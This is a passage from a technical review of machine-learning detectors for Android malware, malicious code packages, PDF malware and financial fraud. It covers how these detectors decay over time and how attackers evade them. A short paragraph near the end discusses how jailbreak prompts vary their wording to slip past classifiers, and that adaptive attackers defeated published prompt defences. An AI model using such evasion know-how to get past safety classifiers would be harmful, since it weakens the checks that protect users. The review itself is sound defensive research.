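In the first stage, the network learns to classify the apps within each month. It also uses contrastive learning to place apps of the same class close together in its representation. Malware families differ too much to fit well in a single cluster, so TIF gives each class several learned reference points. Training moves each app toward the reference points it most resembles, spreads out the reference points within each class, and keeps the centres of the two classes a minimum distance apart.

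The second stage applies contrastive learning to all months together and adds an invariance penalty, which grows if rescaling the network's output would reduce the error in any one month. This penalty is almost the same as the practical version of IRM. Zheng and colleagues describe using a separate scale for each month as an improvement on IRM, but their algorithm resets every scale to 1 for each batch of apps, so the separate scales make little difference.

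### Results from 2015 to 2025

To summarise a detector's performance over time, Zheng and colleagues use the area under time (AUT), a score from the TESSERACT evaluation framework. With F1(t) as the score in month t and N as the number of months,

AUT = 1/(N − 1) · Σ [F1(t) + F1(t + 1)] / 2

where the sum runs over each pair of neighbouring months. If a detector scores 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 in three successive months, the pairs average 0.85 and 0.70, and the AUT is 0.775.

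Most of the tests use DeepDrebin, a small neural network that takes the same features as the older linear detector Drebin. TIF raised DeepDrebin's AUT from 0.859 to 0.928 for 2015 and from 0.616 to 0.654 for 2025. It also helped two detectors that use other features. For 2015, it raised the AUT of Malscan, which uses the pattern of calls between an app's functions, from 0.842 to 0.902, and that of BERTroid, which applies a language model to the list of permissions, from 0.771 to 0.833. Their gains shrank to about 0.04 by 2025.

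TIF delays the decay by a year or two but does not stop it. Its score for 2017 (0.815) is about the same as ordinary DeepDrebin's for 2016, and its score for 2021 (0.717) is about the same as DeepDrebin's for 2019. TIF's score for 2015 was also close to that of a detector that Zheng and colleagues retrained every month on newly labelled apps, even though TIF used no labels from that year.

The scores are more useful for comparing detectors within a year than for comparing one year with another. Malware made up about 30% of the 2015 apps but only 10% to 15% each year from 2016 to 2024, and a higher share makes a high F1 easier to reach. The 2025 data contain only 116 malicious apps. The scores also fall so smoothly that they may be running averages from January 2015, although the paper labels them annual. If so, the detectors' actual annual scores in the later years were lower than the reported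 ones.

Even a score of 0.65 may be weaker than it looks, because Zheng and colleagues say they measure macro-F1. A detector that flags nothing scores about 0.47 on that metric when 10% of apps are malicious.

A separate test compares malware families that were in the 2014 data with families that were not. TIF improved the AUT by 5.8% on known families and by 3.2% on new ones. Over the full series of test apps, it raised the score from 0.714 to 0.756 for known families and from 0.658 to 0.682 for new ones. So training for invariance helps against new families, but less than against known ones. The division is imperfect because about a third of the test malware counted as known has no family label and may include new families.

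### What the invariance penalty adds

TIF combines contrastive learning with the penalty, but only the penalty tests invariance across months. Zheng and colleagues also trained DeepDrebin with both contrastive stages and without the penalty.

| Test year | Ordinary training | Contrastive learning only | Contrastive learning and penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 0.859 | 0.913 | 0.928 |
| 2016 | 0.813 | 0.854 | 0.877 |
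| 2018 | 0.726 | 0.750 | 0.794 |
| 2019 | 0.713 | 0.742 | 0.769 |
| 2020 | 0.700 | 0.731 | 0.732 |
| 2021 | 0.689 | 0.720 | 0.717 |
| 2023 | 0.638 | 0.658 | 0.665 |

In 2015, contrastive learning accounts for 0.054 of the total gain of 0.069, and the penalty for the other 0.015. The penalty's contribution grows to 0.044 in 2018, more than that of contrastive learning, and disappears by 2020. The differences in the last three rows are no larger than the variation between training runs.

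The timing of the benefit changes when the second stage leaves out contrastive learning. Adding the penalty then barely changes the 2015 score (0.902 without it, 0.900 with it) but raises the 2021 score from 0.704 to 0.731. The penalty seems to help in both cases, but how long the benefit lasts depends on the rest of the training. Zheng and colleagues did not test the penalty without any contrastive learning.

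The length of the training periods also matters. Dividing the 2014 training data into months gave the best scores through 2018, but quarters were better from 2019 onward, with 0.750 against 0.717 in 2021. A developer at the end of 2014 would have had no data showing which division would score better in later years. The same problem arose with IRM on Colored MNIST.

Twelve months are also very few domains for this many features, since IRM's guarantee requires more domains than misleading features even in a simple linear model. In *Robust Machine Learning for Malware Detection over Time*, Angioni, Demetrio and colleagues (2022) extracted 465,608 Drebin features from apps of the same year. Many of these are probably harmless, but twelve domains aren't enough to identify all the misleading ones. Data from 2014 also can't show how malware would change in response to Android 8.0, which came out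 in 2017.

### Limiting features that are already fading

Angioni and colleagues take a more direct approach. They look for features that are already becoming less useful during the training period and limit the detector's reliance on them. Their method works on Drebin, which adds up a weight w_j for every feature j that an app has and flags the app if the total is high enough. If m_j is the monthly change in the share of malware with feature j, the average score of malware changes each month by about

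Σ_j w_j · m_j

Each product w_j · m_j is the feature's temporal feature stability, or T-stability. A large negative value means the feature is lowering malware scores toward the threshold.

A feature's T-stability is negative when a sign of malware becomes less common in malware, or when a sign of benign apps becomes more common in malware. For example, an app can ask Android to notify it whenever the user installs another app, through a message called PACKAGE_ADDED. Drebin gave this feature a weight of 0.703 as a sign of malware, but the share of malware with it was falling by about 3.2 percentage points a month, so its T-stability is −0.022. A link to google.com had a weight of −0.437 as a sign of a benign app, but the share of malware with it was rising by 4.9 points a month, so its T-stability is −0.021.

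About 100 features caused most of the decay. Angioni and colleagues retrained the detector with a cap on the size of those features' weights, which let it use them without relying on them heavily. Ordinary Drebin, trained on 2014 apps, caught 76.4% of malware in the first test month and 28.8% in the sixteenth. With a tight cap, the detector caught less than 70% of malware at first but mostly stayed between 50% and 60% after that, before dropping to 35.8% near the end of the two-year test.

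Zheng and colleagues ran the same method on their longer series. TIF needs a neural network, so its scores here are for DeepDrebin.

| Test year | Drebin | Drebin with T-stability | DeepDrebin with TIF |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 0.858 | 0.824 | 0.928 |
| 2018 | 0.724 | 0.718 | 0.794 |
| 2019 | 0.700 | 0.726 | 0.769 |
| 2021 | 0.645 | 0.716 | 0.717 |
| 2023 | 0.610 | 0.662 | 0.665 |
| 2025 | 0.595 | 0.636 | 0.654 |

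T-stability lowers the score until 2018 and raises it from 2019. It only caps some of the weights in a linear model, but from 2021 to 2023 it scores almost as high as TIF. An operator who retrains every year would prefer TIF because of its large early advantage. T-stability is simpler and does nearly as well for a detector that has to run for many years without updates.

T-stability depends on trends in the training period continuing, but malware doesn't always change so steadily. *McNdroid* (2026), a benchmark of Android malware, trains detectors on apps from 2013 and finds that they sometimes do no worse on distant years than on nearer ones. Data can also shift for reasons other than time. In *Breaking Out from the Tesseract* (Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues, 2025), detectors performed very differently on two Android datasets that cover the same period. Dividing one dataset into months would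 not expose features that depend on how its creators collected the apps.

### Disagreement about which features last

Zheng and colleagues also examined which features TIF relies on for Airpush and Hiddad. They highlight PACKAGE_ADDED and a similar message, USER_PRESENT, which Android sends when the user unlocks the phone. They reason that adware has to detect when someone is using the phone, however its code is written, so these features should last.

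Angioni and colleagues list the same two features among the most unstable. In their data, the share of malware with USER_PRESENT fell by 2.6 percentage points a month. Both findings could be correct, since a feature can become rarer and still be more common in malware than in benign apps. The case study also covers only two adware families, whereas Angioni and colleagues measured all malware. But a feature can seem essential to an attack and still be in rapid decline, so researchers need to measure its trend even when they have a plausible explanation for why it would last.

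The full rankings support the explanation less well than the selected examples do. TIF's most important features for Airpush include the addresses of an advertising network and a standard web address found in the layout files of many Android apps. Ordinary DeepDrebin also ranks USER_PRESENT and PACKAGE_ADDED second and third for Hiddad, so relying on them is not specific to invariance training.

### Fewer updates

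A detector that decays more slowly needs less retraining. Zheng and colleagues compared TIF with HCC, a method that regularly updates a detector with newly labelled apps. Whenever a detector's F1 for the next month fell below 0.90, they updated it with labels for the 100 apps it was least confident about. From 2015 to 2021, HCC needed 65 updates and TIF needed 38, so TIF required 2,700 fewer labels.

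The saving depends on the operator knowing the true F1 each month, which would require labels for all of that month's apps. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge this and use the rule only to compare how long the two detectors last. In practice, an operator would need some other sign that the detector was failing, and a late or false warning could change the saving.

### Malicious packages in another programming language

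Malware also spreads through public collections of code packages, such as npm for JavaScript and PyPI for Python. An attacker uploads a package that steals data or runs commands when a programmer installs it. Attackers sometimes copy an attack from one collection to the other, so a detector trained on npm might also catch malware on PyPI.

Zhang, Huang and colleagues tested this in *Killing Two Birds with One Stone* (2023, published in a journal in 2025) with a detector called Cerebro. Its 16 features describe behaviour, such as reading sensitive information, sending data or running hidden code, in terms that apply to both languages. Cerebro puts the behaviours in their likely order of execution, describes them in words and passes the description to a fine-tuned language model. The table shows the results with the model RoBERTa.

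| Training packages | Test packages | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyPI | PyPI | 96.0% | 91.7% |
| npm | npm | 98.5% | 92.9% |
| npm | PyPI | 75.1% | 44.1% |
| PyPI | npm | 46.5% | 92.7% |
| Both | PyPI | 96.1% | 90.9% |
| Both | npm | 98.9% | 93.9% |

The detector trained on npm missed more than half of the malicious Python packages. The one trained on PyPI caught most malicious JavaScript packages, but its precision implies it also flagged about 38% of the benign ones. Features with the same meaning in both languages were therefore not enough for reliable transfer. Training on both collections was little better than training on the test collection alone.

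The choice of model made a large difference. When Zhang and colleagues gave the same 16 features to a decision tree, it caught about 90% of malicious packages in the collection it was trained on, but its recall across collections was only 11.0% on PyPI and 8.4% on npm. The language model's general knowledge of what the behaviours mean probably helped Cerebro transfer better than the tree.

A newer detector, PyGuard, relies on that knowledge much more. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Cutting the Gordian Knot*, used the language model GPT-4.1 to describe what suspicious Python code does, then searched for sequences of actions that occur almost only in malicious or almost only in benign code. They found 304 such patterns. Without any changes for JavaScript, PyGuard classified 98.07% of 1,762 npm packages correctly, compared with 87.32% for Cerebro. But GPT-4.1 without the patterns was already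 96.71% accurate. The patterns reduced missed malicious packages from 43 to 20, so they do help on JavaScript, but most of the performance comes from the language model.

The patterns helped more on newer Python packages, raising accuracy from 87.46% to 97.37%. This is better evidence that they could help detect later attacks, although the language stayed the same. The malicious npm packages came from a collection published in 2020, so some of them, or reports about them, may have been in GPT-4.1's training data.

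Language models have also done well on Android malware without training on older apps. *Moirae* (2026) uses several language-model agents to examine what an app does when it runs. Its accuracy stayed between about 87% and 92% on apps from 2017 to 2021, while that of CL-Malware, a detector trained on apps from 2011 to 2016, fell from 92.46% to 61.50%. Moirae's recall still dropped to about 77% on the 2021 apps, because some malicious behaviour never started during the examination. *MARD* (2026), which also uses language-model agents, reports an F1 above 84% in each of five years.

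These results are not directly comparable with TIF's. TIF was trained only on apps from 2014, whereas a current language model has probably been trained on text written after 2021, including reports on the malware in these tests. A fair test of whether a language model can detect future attacks would need malware that appeared after its training data ended.

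## PDF malware and features an attacker cannot remove

The selection methods above rely on how features behaved in past data. A feature can also be expected to last if the attack cannot work without it. For example, a PDF that runs a malicious script when opened must contain the script and an instruction to run it. In *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2017) tested whether such conserved features help PDF malware detectors catch files that attackers have disguised.

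### Finding the conserved features

A PDF is a collection of linked objects, such as pages, images and scripts. Two of the detectors in the study, SL2013 and its successor Hidost, record which structural paths a file contains. These are chains of links from the top of the file to an object. For example, /OpenAction/JS leads to a script that runs when the file opens. SL2013 checks for 6,087 paths and Hidost for 961. A third detector, PDFRate, uses 135 features of a file's content and metadata. Tong and colleagues also made a simplified version, PDFRate-B, which records only whether each feature is zero.

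They identified conserved paths by experiment:

1. Remove one object from a known malicious file and open the result in a sandbox, an isolated system that records what the file does. If the malicious behaviour continues, the path to that object is not conserved.
2. Replace each remaining object with a harmless one and test again. A path is conserved in that file only if both changes stop the attack.
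3. Combine the lists from many files. Discard a path if the files that work without it outnumber those that need it by three to one or more.

This left eight features for SL2013, seven for Hidost and four for PDFRate-B. Half of SL2013's eight involve JavaScript. Others, such as /Pages, also occur in ordinary files, so a feature can be essential to an attack and still be weak evidence of whether a file is malicious.

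Choosing features by how well they predict the label can miss conserved ones. When Tong and colleagues used a penalty to cut SL2013 to eight features, only three of the eight were conserved. They had to keep 510 features to include all the conserved ones.

### Hardening a detector

The simplest way to use conserved features is to discard all the others. A version of SL2013 with only its eight conserved features withstood every attack by EvadeML, a program that alters malicious PDFs and checks that they still work. But at a false positive rate of 4%, it missed 11% of ordinary malware. Flagging every file that contains JavaScript did only slightly worse, missing 14% at the same false positive rate.

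Tong and colleagues got better results by keeping all the features and using the conserved ones to make training more realistic. Their method simulates an attacker who starts with the features m of a malicious file and looks for new values x that

minimise f(x) + λ · Σ_i (x_i − m_i)², with x_i = m_i for every conserved feature i

Here f is the detector's score, which is lower for files that look benign. Each feature is 0 or 1, so the sum is the number of features the attacker has changed, and λ sets the penalty for each change. The developer adds the simulated attacks to the training data as malware, retrains the detector, and repeats. Without the condition on conserved features, the simulated attacker could delete the script, and the developer would then be training the detector on harmless files labeled as malware.

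The table shows the percentage of 100 malicious test files that EvadeML failed to disguise.

| Training | SL2013 | Hidost |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 16% | 2% |
| Simulated attacks, no features fixed | 62% | 70% |
| Simulated attacks, conserved features fixed | 87% | 100% |
| Simulated attacks, only JavaScript features fixed | 100% | 53% |
| Attacks made by EvadeML itself | 96% | 98% |

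Holding the conserved features fixed improved both detectors, and their AUC on ordinary files stayed at about 0.998 or higher. The benefit depended on which features were fixed, since fixing only the JavaScript features worked better for SL2013 but much worse for Hidost. PDFRate-B withstood EvadeML without any hardening, so its results don't show whether fixing features helps.

Training on EvadeML's own attacks did about as well in this test. But against MalGAN, a different attack program, most detectors trained that way caught none of the attacks, while those hardened with conserved features caught all of them. This is good evidence that conserved features help with attacks missing from the training data, although MalGAN's attacks existed only as lists of feature values, not as working PDFs.

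Tong and colleagues also wrote an attack that exploits a flaw in the program that measures PDFRate's features. The malicious script was still in the file, but the measurements no longer showed it. A detector that used only conserved features caught none of these files, while the hardened PDFRate-B, which uses all 135 features, caught 98%. An attack may be able to hide a feature it needs, which is a reason to keep other features as well.

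### Newer files and other kinds of attack

In *Analyzing PDFs like Binaries*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the conserved-feature detector and tested it on about 45,000 newer files. Its detection rate fell only from 99.75% to 97.31%, but its false positive rate rose from 4.96% to 12.59%. At the newer rates, if 1% of files were malicious, about 93 of every 100 alarms would be false. Malicious files must keep certain features for the attack to work, but benign files can acquire those features too. The newer benign files included interactive forms, which may contain more scripts. The steady detection rate is weak evidence for conserved features, because every other detector in the comparison also caught about 97% or 98% of the newer malware.

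Liu and colleagues' own detector translates each PDF object into code-like text and encodes it with a language model. The most robust version flagged 4.8% of the newer benign files. It also caught every file in a test where attackers had inserted malicious content into benign PDFs, while the conserved-feature detector caught somewhat more than half. But the language model had been trained on the newer files, without their labels. A version not trained on them flagged 8.6% of the benign files and caught less than 20% of the files with inserted malicious content.

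A feature is also conserved only for a particular kind of attack. An attacker cannot remove the script from a script-based attack but can switch to an attack that needs no script. VirusTotal (2025), a malware-scanning service, describes malicious PDFs that contain no executable code and instead trick the reader, for example with a QR code that leads to a fraudulent site. TechRadar's *Watch out* describes research by the security company Check Point, which found that JavaScript attacks in PDFs have become less common, partly because they are easier to detect.

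### Features an attacker can only increase

Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025), in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, doubt that Windows malware has many features that attackers cannot change. If a detector examines a program without running it, an attacker can alter almost anything the detector measures, usually by adding useless material. Removing material is harder, especially for criminals who bought the malware without its source code. Gimenez and colleagues therefore look for features that an attacker can only increase, such as the number of sections in a program. The share of bytes with a certain value does not qualify, because adding other bytes lowers it.

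They combine these features with a monotone classifier, whose score never falls when a feature rises. If φ(P) is the list of features of program P, and P′ is an altered version, then

φ(P′) ≥ φ(P) implies f(φ(P′)) ≥ f(φ(P))

So if the detector flags the original program, it also flags every version the attacker can make from it.

Gimenez and colleagues turned this into a feature selection rule by examining 1,033 disguised programs and keeping only the features whose values no disguise had lowered. With all features, a random forest withstood all eight test attacks on 81% of malware samples. With the selected features, it withstood them on 100%, and its AUC fell only from 0.962 to 0.952. Feature selection clearly worked here, but the rule uses examples of attackers' responses, which ordinary datasets do not contain. The disguises used for selection also seem to come from the same toolkit as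 the test attacks, so the result may not extend to other attacks. A random forest isn't monotone, so its robustness isn't guaranteed. Monotone decision trees are guaranteed to withstand the changes covered by the selection, but their AUC was 0.867, compared with 0.938 for similar trees without the restriction.

A newer Android detector, MalSets, avoids most of this loss. Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026), in *More Is Never Less*, use a neural network to turn each feature s of an app into a list of numbers h_1(s), h_2(s) and so on. For each position j, the detector keeps only the largest value in the app's set of features S:

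r_j(S) = max over s in S of h_j(s)

Adding harmless code cannot lower these maximums. The final score is a weighted sum of them with no negative weights, so the score cannot fall either. An earlier monotone detector lost about 13% of its detection rate because it could not count benign features as evidence that a file was harmless. MalSets performs as well as the best ordinary detectors when nobody is attacking it.

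Herzog and colleagues trained MalSets on apps from 2021, updated it with 400 labelled apps a month, and tested it on apps from July 2022 to December 2024. None of five kinds of attack that add content evaded it, including one with full knowledge of the model. The design guarantees that adding content to an app MalSets would flag, old or new, cannot prevent the app from being flagged. The guarantee does not cover attacks that remove or obfuscate code, or malware that MalSets would miss anyway. Malware from a new family may score too low to be flagged even if the attacker adds nothing.

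### Stability, causation and cost

Comparing datasets tests only whether a feature is stable, which is easy to confuse with two other properties. A feature is stable if its relation to the label was the same in all past data. It is causal if changing it would change the label. It is hard to change if an attacker would lose time, money or the attack itself by changing it.

Tong and colleagues give the example of whether a PDF names an author, a predictive feature that attackers can easily change. Attackers often don't bother to fill in this field. The pattern could hold in every past dataset, because attackers had no reason to change it, and disappear once detectors relied on it. Tests over time do not rule this out either. The Android detectors trained for stability over time faced only natural drift. According to *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026), no earlier study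 had tested a malware detector based on domain adaptation against deliberate evasion.

A feature can also be expensive for an attacker to change even if it doesn't cause the misuse. Chen, Liao and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Security Classifiers with Verified Global Robustness Properties*, studied 6,125 advertisements for Twitter accounts on an underground forum. Accounts with more followers sold for more. Those with usernames of up to four characters cost $1,598 on average, compared with $298 for longer names. An account can send spam whatever the length of its username, but a spammer who wants a short one to look legitimate has to pay more. Chen and colleagues used such prices to decide how a spam detector may respond to each feature. For example, the detector is allowed to lower an account's spam score when it gains followers, but not when it loses them. Enforcing five kinds of restriction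 lowered the detection rate, originally 87.0%, by 5.4% and raised the false positive rate by 0.1%.

Whether a feature is causal can depend on what the label means. If "malicious" means that a file does harm when someone opens it, the script is a cause, and removing it makes the file benign. If "malicious" means that the author intended harm, the script is an effect of that intention. An attacker loses just as much by removing the script under either definition.

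### People who respond to a classifier

Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, study people who change their behaviour to get a better result from a classifier. A person with features x chooses the change a that maximises

f(x + a) − c(a; x)

where f is the classifier's output and c is the cost of the change. If the change affects the prediction but not the true label, it is gaming. If it improves both, it is improvement. In their example, a software company favours applicants who contribute to open-source projects. If contributing makes people better programmers, applicants who do more of it improve. If good programmers simply tend to contribute more, the extra contributions are gaming.

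Miller and colleagues prove that designing classifiers to encourage improvement requires solving a causal problem. Suppose a method could find such a classifier whenever one exists. For any two directly related variables, a researcher could treat one as the label and let people freely change only the other. The method would succeed only if the variable people can change is a cause of the label. Repeating this for each pair would reveal the direction of every causal link, which researchers generally cannot learn from ordinary data.

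The proof assumes that people act at least approximately in their own best interest, that the designer knows how hard it is for them to change their features, and that changing a cause can always improve the average outcome. Even then, the designer doesn't always need to use only causal features. A test score is an effect of knowledge, but using it can still encourage learning if studying is easier than cheating.

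The theorem offers no way to stop attackers, who want to keep doing harm. *Causal Strategic Classification* (2023) explains that standard models of strategic classification assume the true label stays fixed when people change their features, which describes an attacker better than a job applicant. But Miller and colleagues' framework does show the need for separate evidence on what a change does to the label (the causal model) and whether anyone will make it (the cost function). Conserved features link the two, because changing one makes the file harmless, which counts as improvement in their terms and gains the attacker nothing.

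### Fraud and prompts

Tong and colleagues suggest that links and attachments could be conserved features in spam, as could certain database commands in attacks on databases. Their method covers only features that are present or absent, whereas many fraud features are amounts. A bank also has no sandbox for testing whether a fraud would still succeed after one detail changed.

For fraud, it makes more sense to ask how much changing a feature costs the attacker. *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness* (2022) proposes limiting simulated attackers by their costs instead of by how similar the altered transaction is to the original. One of its examples is a detector that uses a payment's amount and the device that sent it. A thief can make smaller payments to look less suspicious, but then steals less with each one. The amount is therefore partly conserved,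 and a bank could estimate how much money a thief would give up by changing it.

Features an attacker cannot remove are harder to find in prompts than in PDF malware, because the same harmful request can take many forms. A jailbreak has to convey what the attacker wants in a way the model understands, so it must keep part of its meaning, but it doesn't have to keep any particular word or phrase. Recognising that meaning in any wording is the problem the classifier is supposed to solve. Such features may be easier to find in the model's answer, since an answer that helps someone do harm has to contain the harmful information in some form.

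Adaptive attackers defeated many published defences against malicious prompts, according to *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025). Tests on held-out datasets don't include such attackers, so they cannot show whether the features a classifier relies on are hard for an attacker to change.

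## Bitcoin fraud detection before and after a black-market closure

Criminal activity can also change for reasons unrelated to a detector, such as when police shut down an illegal online market. One such closure happened during the test period of the Elliptic dataset, which researchers often use to compare methods of detecting illicit Bitcoin payments. Weber, Weidele and colleagues (2019) introduced the dataset in *Anti-Money Laundering in Bitcoin* and found that every detector they tried did badly after the closure. Other researchers have since tested invariance methods on the same data.

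### The dataset and the detectors

The dataset contains 203,769 Bitcoin transactions and 234,355 payment links between them. Elliptic, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments, labelled 4,545 of the transactions illicit and 42,019 licit, and left the rest unlabelled. The label depends on who initiated the transaction. Illicit senders include scams, ransomware groups and Ponzi schemes, and licit ones include exchanges and miners. Of the 166 features, 94 "local" features describe the transaction itself and 72 summarise its neighbours in the payment network.

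The transactions come from 49 snapshots, or time steps, about two weeks apart. Weber and colleagues trained classifiers on the first 34 steps and tested them on the last 15. They used both standard classifiers and graph neural networks, which combine each transaction's features with those of the transactions linked to it by payments.

| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 40.4% | 59.3% | 0.481 |
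| Small neural network | 69.4% | 61.7% | 0.653 |
| Random forest | 95.6% | 67.0% | 0.788 |
| Graph network (GCN) | 81.2% | 51.2% | 0.628 |
| Graph network with weights that change over time (EvolveGCN) | 85.0% | 62.4% | 0.720 |

These scores combine the periods before and after the closure, which came at step 43. Weber and colleagues don't name the market. Šafář, Pluskal and colleagues (2026), in *The Enemy of Reproducibility is Opacity*, placed the snapshots between January 2016 and October 2017, which puts step 43 around mid-July 2017. Police shut down two large markets, AlphaBay and Hansa, that month.

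### Why detection collapsed

Maganti (2026), in *When Graph Structure Becomes a Liability*, measured the decline step by step with GraphSAGE, another graph network.

| Time step | Illicit share of labelled transactions | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | 13.6% | 83.4% | 0.784 |
| 38 | 14.7% | 57.7% | 0.510 |
| 42 | 11.1% | 36.0% | 0.346 |
| 43 | 1.8% | 5.6% | 0.016 |
| 46 | 0.3% | 1.3% | 0.012 |
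| 49 | 11.8% | 4.0% | 0.027 |

The detector was already getting worse before the closure, and it almost completely stopped working afterward. Its average F1 was 0.381 over steps 35 to 42 and 0.028 over steps 43 to 49. These figures seem to come from a weaker version of GraphSAGE than the one in Maganti's main comparison, which scored 0.69 over the whole test period. But Maganti reports that every model collapsed after step 42, including the random forest with the best overall F1, 0.82.

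Maganti attributes the collapse to the lower share of illicit transactions, which made the old threshold unsuitable. A lower share does reduce F1, but not by this much. If Weber and colleagues' random forest kept the same recall and false positive rate, its F1 would still be about 0.75 at an illicit share of 1.8% and about 0.56 at 0.3%.

Recall is calculated from illicit transactions alone, so making them rarer cannot lower it if the detector and threshold stay fixed. Yet GraphSAGE's average recall fell from 54% to 9% after the closure. At step 49, the illicit share was back to its training level, but the detector still caught only 4% of illicit transactions. A different threshold would not have helped much, because average precision, which measures how well a detector ranks illicit transactions above licit ones, fell from 0.483 to 0.031. Random ordering would score about 0.033, since Maganti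 puts the illicit share at 3.3% for the late period.

More likely, the remaining illicit transactions were of a different kind. The illicit share dropped by more than four fifths in a single step, which suggests that much of the earlier illicit activity was connected to the market. Features of that activity would have stopped being useful when it ended. Maganti objects that the overall distribution of features hardly changed, but a change confined to illicit transactions would barely show there, because more than 95% of labelled transactions in most of these steps were licit. The public data don't include each sender's category, so researchers cannot check directly which kinds of crime disappeared.

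Šafář and colleagues found another possible reason by working out what most of Elliptic's disguised features measure. Only 21 of the 94 "local" features describe the transaction itself. The others describe the Bitcoin addresses involved, for example by the total amount an address has received. Elliptic calculated these values once, after the end of the test period, so they include information from the future. Each address also has the same values every time it appears, and the labels depend on the sending address, so a model can score well by recognising addresses from the training data. A detector that had learned the market's addresses would lose this clue as soon as the market closed.

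Šafář and colleagues don't measure how much this inflates the scores, but a test on Elliptic++, a related dataset that labels addresses instead of transactions, suggests the effect could be large. In *Revisiting Elliptic++ for Bitcoin Forensics*, Liang, Trimborn and van Giersbergen (2026) split the data by time and recalculated the features using only information available at the time of prediction. A random forest's F1 fell from 0.846 to 0.291, and it no longer did better than logistic regression.

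### Training on artificial domains

An invariance method needs several domains to compare, but a developer may have only one payment network. Wu, Yan and colleagues (2022), in *Handling Distribution Shifts on Graphs*, create artificial domains by editing the network. Their method, EERM, uses several "graph editors", each of which adds or removes a limited number of links. The classifier then trains on all the edited versions. If L_k is its average error on version k, and there are K versions, training looks for the classifier that

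minimises Var(L_1, …, L_K) + β · (L_1 + … + L_K) / K

The first term is the variance of the errors, which is zero if the classifier does equally well on every version. The second is the average error, which keeps training from producing a classifier that is equally bad on all of them. Meanwhile, the editors are trained to make the variance as large as possible, which favors changes that expose the classifier's reliance on particular links.

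Suppose there are two versions of the network. One classifier has errors of 0.10 and 0.50 on them, and another has 0.35 on both. Ordinary training selects the first because its average error is lower, at 0.30. EERM minimizes the variance of the errors plus β times their average, so its selection depends on β. The first classifier's variance is 0.04 and the second's is zero. With β = 0.5, their totals are 0.19 and 0.175, and EERM selects the second. With β = 1, the totals are 0.34 and 0.35, and it selects the first.

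Wu and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, a classifier that is both invariant and as informative as possible has the lowest worst-case error. One assumption is that the relation between the misleading features and the label can change arbitrarily across domains. EERM's editors change only the links between transactions, not each transaction's own features or label, so the artificial domains contain no new kinds of crime.

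On Elliptic, Wu and colleagues dropped the first six steps, which had very few illicit transactions. They trained on steps 7 to 11, used the next five to choose settings, and tested on steps 17 to 49 in nine groups. EERM improved F1 over ordinary training by an average of 9.6% with GraphSAGE and 10.0% with GPR-GNN, another graph network.

The test includes the closure, which falls in the middle of the seventh group if each group covers four steps. Only the last two groups would then lie wholly after it, so most of the average gain comes from earlier periods. Wu and colleagues report that both methods got worse after the seventh group, but EERM declined less than ordinary training and kept some advantage. They describe the closure as an outside event that nobody could have predicted from the limited training data.

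An experiment by Maganti helps to explain why editing links would not be enough. GraphSAGE had an F1 of 0.290 with the real payment links, 0.316 with no links and 0.380 with randomly rearranged ones. The real links were therefore misleading, and relying on them less could improve the score. But all three versions collapsed after step 42, even the one with no links, so most of the problem must have been in the features of the transactions themselves, which EERM's editors do not change.

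### A test on voucher abuse

There is little direct evidence outside the Elliptic dataset on whether invariance helps detect fraud. The best recent test concerns online shopping rather than card payments or bank accounts. In *CATeye*, Tian, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied people who use fake accounts to redeem discount vouchers on Lazada, a shopping platform in Southeast Asia. They trained detectors on Indonesian orders from five consecutive days in May 2025. They then tested the detectors, without retraining, on seven later days in Indonesia and nine in Vietnam, the last in late August.

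Each order has 801 attributes, such as the account's age and the payment method. Orders are linked if they share details, such as a delivery address, and also show similar behaviour, such as checking out at nearly the same time. A misleading attribute can therefore do harm both directly and by creating misleading links.

CATeye, Tian and colleagues' method, selects features separately for each order. One small network scores the attributes and keeps the top half. Another does the same for the links, using only the attributes that the first kept. Training rewards correct predictions from the selected information and penalises confident predictions from the discarded attributes. A further term compares domains and gives orders of the same class similar representations, even if they come from different days.

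Tian and colleagues also ran the methods on Elliptic. The table shows average F1 as a percentage.

| Method | Voucher abuse | Elliptic |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 78.3 | 65.9 |
| IRM | 77.4 | 68.2 |
| V-REx | 78.2 | 67.4 |
| DANN | 67.4 | 51.4 |
| EERM | 78.6 | 66.5 |
| CATeye | 81.4 | 76.8 |

V-REx uses the same kind of variance penalty as EERM, but applies it to the real training days instead of edited networks. On voucher abuse, neither method did noticeably better than ordinary training, and IRM and DANN did worse. EERM's gain on Elliptic was much smaller than in Wu and colleagues' test, although the two tests used different networks and time steps. Tian and colleagues stopped testing at step 43, so the Elliptic results don't show how the closure affects any of these methods.

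CATeye beat ordinary training on all 16 days of voucher data, by 1.5 to 6.0 points. The average gain was 4.1 points in Indonesia and 2.2 in Vietnam, so CATeye helped more with later orders in the same country than with orders from a new one. Part of the advantage may come from tuning, because Tian and colleagues searched for good settings for CATeye but used recommended settings for the other methods. On Elliptic, though, CATeye beat the second-best method across the range of settings they tried.

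Tian and colleagues also removed parts of CATeye to see which ones mattered. Choosing attributes at random lowered the average F1 on voucher abuse from 81.4 to 74.9, while choosing links at random lowered it only to 80.4, so it matters which attributes the detector keeps. But they don't report a version that keeps every attribute, and some of the drop may come from random selection discarding useful ones. Removing the term that compares days lowered F1 by only 0.5 points. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from learning which attributes are informative and discouraging reliance on the rest, with little from checking that patterns hold across domains. The five training days were consecutive and from one country, so they may not have differed enough for the comparison to reveal much.

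Another limitation is that Tian and colleagues labelled orders with expert-written rules. The test therefore measures how well a detector reproduces those rules in new periods and countries. If abusers invented a method that the rules didn't cover, the test would not count those orders as abuse.

### Rare cases, late labels and fraudsters who react

Fraud is rare, so false alarms can easily outnumber real detections. Weber and colleagues say that false positives of more than 90% are standard in the anti-money-laundering industry, apparently meaning the share of alarms that are false. The right threshold also changes with the amount of fraud:

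odds of fraud after seeing the features = odds before × strength of the evidence

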